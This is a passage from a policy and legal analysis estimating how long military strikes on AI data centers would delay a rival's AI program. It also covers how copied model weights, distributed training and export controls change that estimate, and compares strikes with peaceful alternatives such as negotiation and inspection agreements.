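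Iran and Ukraine carried out these attacks as part of wars that had already begun, and neither was trying to keep a rival from finishing a dangerous AI system. Iran said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. *'We always respond in kind'* (Hyatt, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky described the strikes on Russian data centers as a response to Russian strikes on Ukraine's. According to one news report, *Ukraine's Drone Strikes on Yandex Data Centers Disrupt Russia's Digital Core* (Rivera, 2026), Kyiv described the strikes as an effort to dismantle Russia's AI infrastructure. Even if that was one of the aims, Ukraine was weakening the economy of a country that had invaded it. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) accordingly discusses the Russian and Ukrainian strikes under the laws on wartime targeting.

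The attacks still show that a service can come back long before the building is repaired. Amazon's customers moved to other data centers, and Yandex had most of its services running within weeks. An AI program could do the same if it had spare chips elsewhere, but otherwise it would have to wait for new ones.

### Counting the months

How long the wait lasts depends mainly on how fast the program was adding chips before the strike. A simple calculation shows why.

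Suppose a country's installed compute doubles every T months. Without a strike, it will have 2^(t/T) times its present compute after t months. A strike now destroys a share f of the present chips, and new chips keep arriving on schedule. After t months the country therefore has 2^(t/T) − f times its present compute. The lag, L, is the number of months by which that amount is behind schedule, so 2^((t − L)/T) must equal 2^(t/T) − f. Dividing both sides by 2^(t/T) and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

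L = −T · log₂(1 − f · 2^(−t/T))

If the strike destroys 90 percent of the chips, the lag is 3.3T right after the strike, 0.86T after one doubling period (T) and 0.37T after two. The lag shrinks because the strike removes a fixed number of chips while each month's deliveries are larger than the last.

The best current value for T is about nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. The rate in 2023 was roughly 6 times. Growth may have slowed a little further since, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant. T should strictly be based on the growth of all installed compute, not of new additions, though the two growth rates converge if additions grow at a steady rate for several years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*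 also lists compute capacity as growing 2.6 times a year, which gives a doubling time of just under nine months. Emberson's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* averaged over the years since 2022 and so included the surge of 2023.

If a country's stock of chips doubles every nine months and new chips keep arriving as planned after a strike, destroying 90 percent of the stock puts the country 30 months behind on the first day, 8 months behind after nine months, and 3 months behind after a year and a half.

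The 30-month figure is easy to misread. It means that the country has only as much compute as it had two and a half years earlier. It does not mean that the country will need 30 months to recover, because chips now arrive much faster than they did then. What matters for self-defence is the delay in reaching a given level of compute. For a level that the country would have reached s months after the date of the strike, the same assumptions give

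delay = T · log₂(1 + f · 2^(−s/T))

The country takes about 8 months to regain the compute it had on the day of the strike. It reaches the level it had expected nine months after the strike about 5 months late, and the level it had expected at eighteen months about 3 months late.

Destroying every chip would not lengthen the delay much. The country would be back at its old level after exactly T months, because the deliveries of one doubling period equal everything installed before it. On these assumptions, a single strike on chips can delay a country from reaching a new level of compute by at most nine months. The hypothetical strike that gained state A a full year would therefore have had to do more than destroy chips.

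Chip sales support this. The world had just over 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about an eighth of the January total.

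### Whose chips, and what they are for

The share destroyed, f, depends on which chips count. The October strikes hit 11 percent of Russia's data-center capacity. By the formula, that would delay a country growing at the world's pace by little more than a month. But the strikes also hit all of Yandex's supercomputers, so f was close to 1 for a company training models on those machines. An attacker that counts a rival's buildings or total capacity may therefore badly misjudge the effect on the project it is worried about.

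The share of chips destroyed can also overstate the delay, because a government can take chips from other users and give them to its most important project. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute. Suppose a country's leading laboratory has a quarter of the national compute, and a strike destroys three quarters of the country's chips. If the government gives the laboratory all the surviving chips, it has as much compute as before, and banks, hospitals and competing laboratories bear the loss. In practice, some of the chips would be the wrong type or in the wrong place, and moving the work would take time.

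A single laboratory's computing power may also grow faster than its country's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which means it doubled about every six months. If T is six months rather than nine, all the delays above shrink by a third.

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of the same quality with fewer chips. If that efficiency also doubled every nine months and the strike did not slow this progress, the 8-month delay would fall to about 6 months and the 5-month delay to about 3. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a strike would probably slow this progress too, and nobody knows by how much.

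Finally, the delay applies only to models the rival has yet to train, not to one whose weights it has already copied to another site.

### Power, investors and chip production

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that new chips arrive on schedule and go straight into service. The table shows the delay if that assumption fails in each of three ways. Delays are in months, rounded, and calculated on the assumption that compute would otherwise double every nine months.

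| What the strike does | Delay in returning to the level on the day of the strike | Delay in reaching the level due 9 months later | Delay in reaching the level due 18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys half the chips | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Destroys 90 percent of the chips | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Destroys all the chips | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Destroys 90 percent, and no new chips can run for a year for lack of power | 12 | 5 | 3 |
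| Destroys 90 percent, and investors buy half as many chips from then on | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Destroys 90 percent, and factories make no new chips for a year | 16 | 10 | 6 |

Losing power mostly delays the program in the near term. In the fourth row, chips keep arriving and are stored until the electricity returns, when they all start at once. The country takes 12 months to recover, but by the time it would have wanted twice its old compute, it is no further behind than if the power had never failed. This probably understates the delay, because a company that can't power its chips may sell them or cancel its order.

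It's hard to say how long new power and buildings would take. AWS had not finished replacing its equipment in the Gulf after six months, but it was working in a region where the war could resume, and it had other data centers to use in the meantime. A builder in a hurry can go much faster. Colossus 1, an American AI data center, doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI, though it had chips available and no bombed site to clear.

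Frightened investors are a longer-lasting problem. If buyers permanently halve their purchases, the country stays about one doubling period, or nine months, behind. The Gulf is a mild example. Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a very large AI campus planned there, and the project is now reportedly under review. The cost of insuring data centers in the region has risen. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed, and Martin points out that no cloud company can promise its customers that its data centers will be safe.

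Amazon itself has not slowed down. It planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, most of it on new infrastructure, and weeks before its September announcement it unveiled another $6 billion campus in Louisiana. So the strikes seem to have moved investment away from the places under attack without reducing the total. That could delay the UAE's AI plans for a long time, but it is a nuisance for an American company with sites around the world. If the strike were on the United States or China, a company could less easily move its main operations out of the country, but either government might pay for the replacement itself.

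Lost chip production makes the most difference in the early months. A country that kept all its chips but received no new ones for a year would be 7 months late in reaching the compute it was due to have after nine months, compared with 5 months late if it lost 90 percent of its chips but kept receiving new ones. This is because, when compute doubles every nine months, most of the chips a country will have in a year and a half do not exist yet.

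Chip factories also supply countries that have nothing to do with the dispute, and probably the attacker too. A year without new chips would delay everyone who buys them. An attacker worried about falling behind might accept this, but it would have to explain how delaying every buyer was part of defending itself against one state.

### A model of larger strikes

The table treats each effect separately and ignores how compute speeds up research. A strike model published online in 2026 accounts for more of this. It was built to test Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The threat can work only if sabotage would set a program back far enough, and nobody had tried to measure the delay.

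The model combines forecasts of how much compute the United States and China will have with a separate model in which more compute leads to better algorithms. It estimates when each country could train a system of a given ability, up to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The author then removed some of the compute, reran the forecast and measured the difference between the dates. The runs varied in how much compute the strike destroyed, whether it also damaged chip production, whether the attacks continued and whether the government pooled the remaining compute.

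The author's main finding was that attacks on compute would bring "delay, not denial", setting a program back by roughly one to five years.

That range covers very different events. A single attack on existing compute made little difference to the forecast, even when it destroyed 90 percent of it, because new supply soon outweighs the loss, as in the formula. Damage to chip production had a peak effect nearly ten times as large. Combining the two did not raise the peak much, but the effect lasted longer. The most effective option was to destroy 90 percent of all new compute every month indefinitely. That amounts to a permanent war, which the attacker would have to keep justifying on the usual view of necessity.

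No strike in the last year before superintelligence gained more than three years. By then the rival has already installed most of the compute it needs, so cutting off new chips delays it less. Early attacks gained the most time, but the author notes that they would also come when there was the least evidence that the program was dangerous. This is a serious problem for a claim of self-defence, because the stronger a government's evidence of a coming attack, the less time its strike would gain.

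Pooling compute could undo much of the delay. The author assumed that after a strike the government would give nine tenths of the surviving compute, and of all later compute, to the leading company. That company would use it only for research and training, and would stop serving customers, which had taken 37 percent of its compute in the model. Pooling in the same month as a combined strike on compute and chip production nearly cancelled the strike's effect. After weaker attacks on production alone, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

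Iraq responded to the raid on Osirak in a similar way. However, pooling is only a forecast, and it is a strong assumption. A government would have to seize chips from some of its largest companies within weeks, in the middle of a crisis, and then make them work together. If that took a year, pooling would offset less of the delay caused by the strike.

Several other assumptions also make the delay look shorter than it might be. The author assumed that the attacked country would spend whatever it took to stay on schedule, but acknowledged that investors would be wary of building in places that had just been bombed. The author also assumed that AI systems will do more and more AI research themselves, so progress will accelerate. If that feedback is weaker than expected, better algorithms will take longer to make up for the missing chips.

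The delay may also be shorter than these figures suggest, or at least harder to achieve, because they assume that an attack has already destroyed a given percentage of compute. To destroy that much, an attacker would have to hit dozens of sites in a country with nuclear weapons. The author thought a Chinese attack on American compute would be nearly infeasible, and that even a successful one would hurt China's own supply of chips.

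The model covers only compute, so it leaves out the loss of researchers and anything the rival's leaders would do beyond pooling their chips. The author expected them to move their projects into protected sites under military control and to work on capabilities for defeating the next attack. An attacker that wanted time to make AI safer or to negotiate might get it but find the rival less willing to use it for either purpose.

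The model is therefore more useful for ruling out some estimates of the delay than for choosing one. It depends on forecasts of chip supply and AI progress that have wide margins of error, and no event has yet tested it. But by both the model and the simple formula, a strike that only destroys existing chips once gains little time. A government that claimed such a strike would gain several years would have to show which part of the rival's chip supply it had also stopped, and for how long.

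### Buyers and states under export controls

Those results are for a country whose supply of chips keeps growing quickly. Some countries cannot buy advanced chips freely because the United States and its allies restrict exports. These controls are one of the peaceful alternatives to force, and they also change how long a strike would delay an AI program.

If export controls limited a country to doubling its compute every two years, it would need 22 months to recover from a strike that destroyed 90 percent of its chips. A country that doubled its compute every nine months would need 8 months. Recovery time is proportional to the doubling time T, so a country that grows more slowly loses more time from the same damage.

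Russia is closer to a country with no growth at all. If it cannot replace its A100s, the strikes may have stopped some of Yandex's work until the company can repair the damaged machines or find chips on the black market. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes set the country "far behind in the AI race". Martin agrees that they will set Russia back but expects almost no effect on the global race, since Russia was already three to five years behind the United States and China by a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate. Strikes would therefore delay a program like Russia's the longest, but such a program is among the least likely to build a system that another state might want to stop by force.

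The United States, which has the most advanced programs, is in the opposite position. Since 2022, it has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An American company that lost a data center would be free to buy more chips and electricity, though it would have to compete for scarce supplies.

China makes AI chips but also depends on foreign ones. Epoch AI estimates that one of its largest data centers, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest in the United States. The same strike would probably delay China longer than the United States. How much longer depends on how fast China's chip factories are growing and how well export controls work, which is uncertain.

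Controls also change how much of the delay an attacker can credit to its strike. Of the two countries, the free buyer would double its present compute in 9 months, or in 14 if a strike first destroyed 90 percent of its chips. The country under controls would need 24 months without a strike and 37 with one. The strike therefore delays the first country by 5 months and the second by 13. But if the controls are the reason for the second country's slower growth, they would have delayed it by 15 months even without a strike.

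## What does a strike achieve if the model has been copied?

If a rival has trained a model and keeps a copy of the weights at another site, a strike on the data center leaves the rival with the same model and fewer chips to run it on.

### Copying the weights

A model's weights are a file that can be copied without anyone outside the building noticing, and the copy works as well as the original. A reactor, by contrast, stays in one place, and a stock of enriched uranium is a fixed amount of material, even if a state can move or hide it.

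A developer with an hour's warning of an air strike could send its best model abroad before the attack, if it had not already done so. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would copy the model in about 21 minutes, and 100-megabit home broadband would take about a day and a half.

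### Strikes during training

If a strike comes before training ends, the rival may still keep most of its work on the unfinished model. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, because hardware often fails. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) cites a failure rate of 43 percent for one Alibaba training system and notes that developers sometimes save after every step. In an example from *PHOENIX* (2026), a small 2.4-day training run saved its state every 5,000 steps, taking nine seconds each time, so a crash could erase at most about three hours of work.

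Routine checkpoints protect against broken chips. They help after a bombing only if a copy is stored outside the building, and some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf had not kept one. A developer that expected an attack would send its checkpoints elsewhere. Checkpoints are much larger than the finished weights because they also include data that the training algorithm needs to resume, but a 10-gigabit connection could still move one within hours.

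Suppose a training run takes 90 days and a strike destroys the data center on day 60. If the rival keeps daily backups at another site, it loses at most a day of training, plus the time it needs to find other chips. Without backups, it also loses the first 59 days.

Training at several sites protects a program more than copying the model does, because a strike on one site may not stop the run. According to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, Google trained its Gemini model across several sites and kept spare copies of the model so that it could restart faster. OpenAI also used many sites to train GPT-4.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). But in the usual method, all the chips work in step, so a failure in one place can stall the rest.

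Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a way to keep training a model when some of the chips fail. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each training its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. The learners send their changes to a central synchroniser, which waits for a minimum number of them, merges what has arrived and sends back the result. If a learner goes offline, the others carry on. Google simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. With 16 learners, 86 percent of the system's capacity did useful work, compared with 40 percent for a single group.

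The simulated failures were temporary chip outages, which are much milder than the bombing of a building. Still, a strike on one of 16 equal sites would remove a sixteenth of the compute, and the model would survive. A strike on the synchroniser would stop the merging, but every learner would still have a nearly up-to-date copy of the model.

Experiments in training models across distant sites have used small models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions and matched the quality of training in one data center. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, linked three supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometres apart. Sites dropped out four times during one 24-hour run, but no training data was lost. In their main comparison, the model trained at three sites predicted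 text noticeably worse than one trained centrally. That model had 0.6 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is more than 4,000 times larger.

A developer could also deliberately spread a very large program across many sites, and an attacker would then have to hit many of them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a training run using 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large power stations, is technically feasible across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

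Data centers are harder to hide than copies of the weights. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modelled a developer that evades regulators by splitting its chips into units of at most 16 H100-equivalents, connected by ordinary internet. To match the raw training compute of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, it would need 2,880 such units, with hardware costing $2.3 billion. The resulting model would be only as good as one trained centrally with less than a third of that compute. Rahman thinks nobody can hide a data center as large as those leading developers use, because of its power consumption and footprint. An attacker could therefore expect to find most of a leading program's chips, but not every disk that holds the weights.

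### What a copy cannot do by itself

Copied weights are useless without chips to run them, but running one copy takes few chips. AMD, a chip maker, fitted Kimi K3 onto eight of its own processors. An outside user needed 16 older Nvidia chips, according to *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*.

Running a model for a whole economy or army takes far more chips than running a single copy. At eight chips per copy, a country with a million suitable chips could run 125,000 copies of a model like Kimi K3. If a strike destroyed 90 percent of the chips, the remaining chips could run 12,500 copies. Most commercial customers would lose their service, but a government that took over those chips might still have all the copies it wanted.

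Training a successor also takes chips, but the surviving weights give the rival a head start. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after it published K3. It made the new version by giving K3 more reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, rather than by training a new model from scratch. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, that such later-stage techniques can improve a model greatly, typically at low cost. A strike would therefore delay an entirely new model for longer than an upgrade of the old one.

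### Published and stolen weights

In early November 2026 Moonshot put the weights of K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) adds that Huawei has software ready to run the model on its own chips, so users do not need American ones. Willison noted that when K3's weights came out in July, seven companies were already selling access to it through one online marketplace. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, but Moonshot cannot take back the copies. A strike on Moonshot's data centers could slow the company's next model, but others would still have their copies of K3.1 Pro.

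Published models are not far behind the best private ones on some tests. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On cyberattack skills, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an open Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, comparable to a closed Anthropic model released five months earlier. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the large advances that followed. A strike on a private developer would thus leave the rest of the world with models that are somewhat behind. If one of those models is good enough for the attack the striking state fears, the strike would do little to prevent it.

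A model may be copied secretly, through theft. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading companies' security at about level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, enough to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees but not well-resourced states. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney thought that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. These are outsiders' estimates, and security may have improved since, but a government planning a strike could not safely assume that the model had not been stolen.

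If a third state has stolen the rival's weights, bombing the rival leaves that copy intact, and a right of self-defence against the rival does not extend to the third state. A government that bombed its rival's training center to keep it from having a powerful model could also find that the rival had already stolen a comparable one from the government's own companies.

### The comparison with a nuclear program

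Bombing left Iraq with its scientists and Iran with, in all likelihood, much of its enriched uranium. An AI program has something like both.

Knowledge of how to train AI models is fairly similar to knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the techniques behind AI progress as hard to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and the minds of staff. But a training recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, much as Iraq's physicists needed centrifuges. The recipes also keep improving. According to the same report, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer that lost a training run and all its checkpoints, and started again eight months later, would need half as much compute for the same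 result.

The comparison between weights and hidden uranium is less close, and the differences mostly disadvantage the attacker. Iran's uranium needed further enrichment and a warhead, whereas a finished set of weights gives its holder what the RAND report calls "immediate, deployable capability". One file can also run on any number of machines, while uranium in one bomb is not available for another. Inspectors could count the fuel assemblies at Osirak, but nobody can count the copies of a file in the same way, so a promise to delete them would be very hard to check.

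The attacker does have one advantage, because model weights need chips and electricity to run, and a state needs a lot of both to use a model on a large scale. Hidden uranium, by contrast, stays dangerous without a large and visible supply of anything else.

### Evidence and timing

A government that wants to stop a rival from ever having a particular model would do best to strike before training starts, or at least before a useful checkpoint leaves the site. But at that point it has the least evidence that the model will be dangerous.

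| When the strike comes | What it can destroy | What the attacker can know |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Chips and buildings | The rival is building a large data center |
| During training | Chips, and work done since the last off-site backup | Power use, and perhaps leaked test results |
| After training | Chips, and the weights only if no other copy exists | What the model can do, from tests or ordinary use |
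| During an attack that uses the model | The chips running the attack | The attack itself |

In the first row, the AI model whose effects the government fears does not yet exist. In the strike model discussed earlier, early attacks on compute also gained the most time. Timing matters even more for weights, because once they have been copied elsewhere, no strike on the developer can take the model away.

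A government cannot see when a model has been copied, because a developer can copy the weights in minutes with no outward sign. Israel's last-window argument for striking the Osirak reactor relied on the reactor's startup date, which Israel could estimate from the state of construction. A government claiming that it had to strike an AI program on a particular day because the next would be too late would need to show that no useful copy already existed elsewhere. Since backups are routine, it is reasonable to assume that one did.

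Some advocates of sabotage think a strike would still work for a period after the danger became visible. Wildeford and Delaney argued against MAIM that AI development has no clear red lines and that rivals may be unable to see how far a program has progressed. In a comment on their article, a defender of MAIM proposed drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. The commenter wrote that this would probably take months and that other states could detect and disrupt it.

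If that is right, it narrows the gap between evidence and effect. However, those months would mainly produce better methods, which a developer can store as code and notes that take up far less space than weights. A strike in the fourth month might leave the developer with everything it had learned in the first three. Such research would also be poor evidence of an armed attack, because a company might automate its laboratory simply to make money.

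Governments still face pressure to strike early. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If governments believe that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to attack before a rival gets it, especially when the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it that way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would give such power. But a government that expected it to would feel the most pressure to strike while an attack by its rival was still only a possibility, and nearly every state rejects the use of force on that basis.

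Waiting for better evidence can also leave the attacker with no target that meets the requirement of target necessity. Suppose a rival finishes training in March, copies the weights to other sites, and uses the original data center in April for weather forecasting. Destroying that building in April would not make an attack with the model any less likely. It would look more like punishment for training the model, which self-defence does not cover. In practice the rival would probably use the center to run the model or train the next one, but the attacker would need evidence of that use, just as the United States needed evidence of how Iran used its oil platforms.

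### Denying the chips to run the model

A government could answer that destroying the chips is enough, even if copies of the weights survive. A single copy on eight chips might be able to do the work of a few skilled people, but the danger may come from running tens of thousands at once to find weaknesses in computer networks, design weapons or direct drones, which a rival could not do without the chips. On this view, destroying nine tenths of the rival's compute is like destroying nine of its ten missiles. It reduces the attack the rival could make now, so it fits Vaughan Lowe's view of what defensive force may aim at.

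This is a good argument, and its strength depends on how many chips the feared attack needs. In the earlier example of a country with a million chips, an attack that requires 50,000 copies needs 400,000 chips. A strike that leaves only 100,000 would prevent that attack for about three and a half months, if new chips arrive at the pace assumed in the earlier estimates. An attack that requires only 1,000 copies needs 8,000 chips, so a strike would have to destroy more than 99 percent of the country's compute to prevent it. A cyberattack by a small number of capable systems could well be of this second kind. The rival could also send the weights to an uninvolved country and rent chips there.

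Even if the model has been copied, a strike still protects the defender, but probably not for long unless the rival cannot replace its chips. That protection matters most when an attack is close or has begun. If a rival is already using a model to carry out an armed attack, the data center running it is as plausible a target as a missile launcher, and the defender no longer has to guess what the model is for.

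Well before an attack, the argument would justify striking too many data centers. Any suitable chips can run the weights, so if being able to run a dangerous model were enough to make a data center a target, nearly every large one in the country would qualify, and target necessity would rule out very little. A state relying on this argument would have to show that the rival meant to use those particular chips in the attack, and again it is unlikely to have that evidence until late.

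## What would a state have to try before striking?

On the estimates given earlier, a single strike on a rival's chips would delay its AI program by nine months at most. Even a state with good evidence of a coming attack could not justify that strike if a peaceful measure was likely to gain as much time.

### Direct talks

Two governments can talk without a treaty or an inspectorate, so a state can hardly ever claim that talks were unavailable. It is less certain that talks would achieve anything. At the UN in September 2026, the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that relations had already worsened in July over allegations that Moonshot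 had extracted abilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that talks could start with the United States and China formally promising not to attack each other's AI programs. They would then work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. Such promises would not slow either program, but they might make each government less afraid of the other, which would weaken the case for a strike.

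The International Court of Justice gave some guidance on when talks have failed in *Georgia v. Russia* (2011), where it read a treaty as requiring states to negotiate before they sue. It held that a state must make a genuine attempt to negotiate and continue until the talks fail, become futile or reach deadlock. The Court was deciding whether it could hear a case, not whether a state could use force, but it would be strange to ask less of a state that plans to strike. That state would have to identify the program that worried it and say what it wanted changed, not just complain about its rival's ambitions. The United States never raised its concerns about Iran's oil platforms in this way before attacking them.

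A government may object that a complaint would warn the rival. But the rival has probably copied its weights already, and it cannot quickly move a building full of chips. It could put air defences around the building, so the warning could make a strike harder, but so could nearly every negotiation before a war.

### The Security Council

The Security Council has discussed AI mostly in general terms. On 23 September 2026, AI researchers and company executives briefed it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify the risks of the most advanced systems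 (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The Council can also impose binding measures. In 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, and it imposed sanctions when Iran refused. It could make a similar demand about a data center if it judged the AI program there a threat to peace. But any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, and two of them, the United States and China, have the most advanced AI programs. A state that feared either program could reasonably argue that any attempt to get binding measures would fail. It could not make that argument about a small country that hosts a large AI campus, unless a permanent member was protecting that country.

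A state would have to go to the Security Council even if a veto was likely. No member can veto the holding of a meeting, and the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends how to settle it peacefully, although members have often ignored that rule. The state would also have to show its evidence early enough for other governments to test it. The Council can act quickly, as it did after the raid on Osirak, so a state has time to go to it when an attack is months away.

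### An agreement with inspectors

For nuclear programs, governments have a treaty, an inspectorate and a record of negotiated limits. The best example is the July 2015 agreement with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Iran gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium, cut the number of centrifuges it was using to about 5,000, and let IAEA inspectors monitor its declared sites continuously.

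The negotiators measured the agreement by Iran's breakout time, meaning how long it would need to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon. American officials put the breakout time before the agreement at two to three months. The agreement's limits were meant to keep it at a year or more for at least ten years.

The delay from the nuclear agreement with Iran would have depended on what Iran did. If Iran had kept to the limits, it could not have built a bomb for at least ten years. If it had openly broken them, it would have needed nine or ten months longer to make the uranium than without the agreement. The second figure is the fairer comparison with a strike because it assumes the worst about Iran, and it falls within the range of official estimates of the delay from the June 2025 strikes. The agreement would also have given other governments about a year's warning.

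The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not last as long as planned. It took effect in January 2016, the United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019. Critics had objected that the restrictions would expire and that Iran could then legally expand its program. But the limits held for three and a half years, far longer than the eight months between the two bombing campaigns, and inspectors had reported that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew.

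No agreement of this kind exists for AI. The closest thing is the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. Its signers promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive evaluation results, and share warnings about serious incidents. The developers among them also promised to be able to shut down models under their control. The declaration does not limit compute or model capabilities, so it would not delay any AI program.

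The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the first list of signers, which had six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Because neither of the two leading countries signed, the agreement cannot reassure either of them about the other.

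The UN's efforts are also at an early stage. In July 2026 it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was not meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Even if governments meet his deadline, they may set testing standards without limiting anyone's program.

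An AI agreement would most naturally limit chips, because nobody can check that a state has deleted every copy of a model. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work whenever governments decide to. They want governments to build it before anyone needs it. The questions they leave to researchers include which chips inspectors would have to monitor and how to tell whether a known data center was breaking a halt.

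These gaps are serious, but they help the case for a strike less than they seem to. To justify a strike, a government must know where the rival's chips are and what they are doing. That knowledge is already a good part of what it would need to verify a freeze, and on-site inspectors would see more than satellites do.

The table compares one strike with peaceful measures that slow the growth of a rival's compute. Delays are in months, rounded, and assume, as before, that compute would otherwise double every nine months.

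| Measure | Delay in reaching the level due in 9 months | Delay in reaching the level due in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| One strike that destroys 90 percent of the chips | 5 | 3 |
| One-year freeze on new chips, which other countries buy instead | 7 | 4 |
| One-year freeze, with the new chips stored and switched on at the end | 3 | 0 |
| Export controls that slow doubling to 12 months | 3 | 6 |
| Export controls that slow doubling to 24 months | 15 | 30 |

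A one-year freeze does better than the strike only if the rival cannot stockpile chips during the freeze. The rival also keeps every chip it already has, so a freeze does nothing to stop an attack with an existing model. If that is the danger, inspectors would have to seal some of the chips or watch what they were running, which is a harder agreement to reach.

### Export controls

Export controls are the one alternative that governments already use against an AI program, and they do not need the rival's consent. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will keep companies from evading the existing limits this way, according to the Commerce Department bureau that issued it (BIS, 2026).

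Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, counted across linked sites. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

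Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that losing all foreign computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or longer (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

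If that forecast is right, the delay would keep growing. Suppose Moonshot would have released models in months 6, 12 and 18, but now releases them in months 12, 24 and 36. The first is 6 months late, the second 12 and the third 18. But the delay from a single strike shrinks as new chips arrive. In the table, after about a year, even controls that only slow doubling from nine months to twelve gain more time than the strike.

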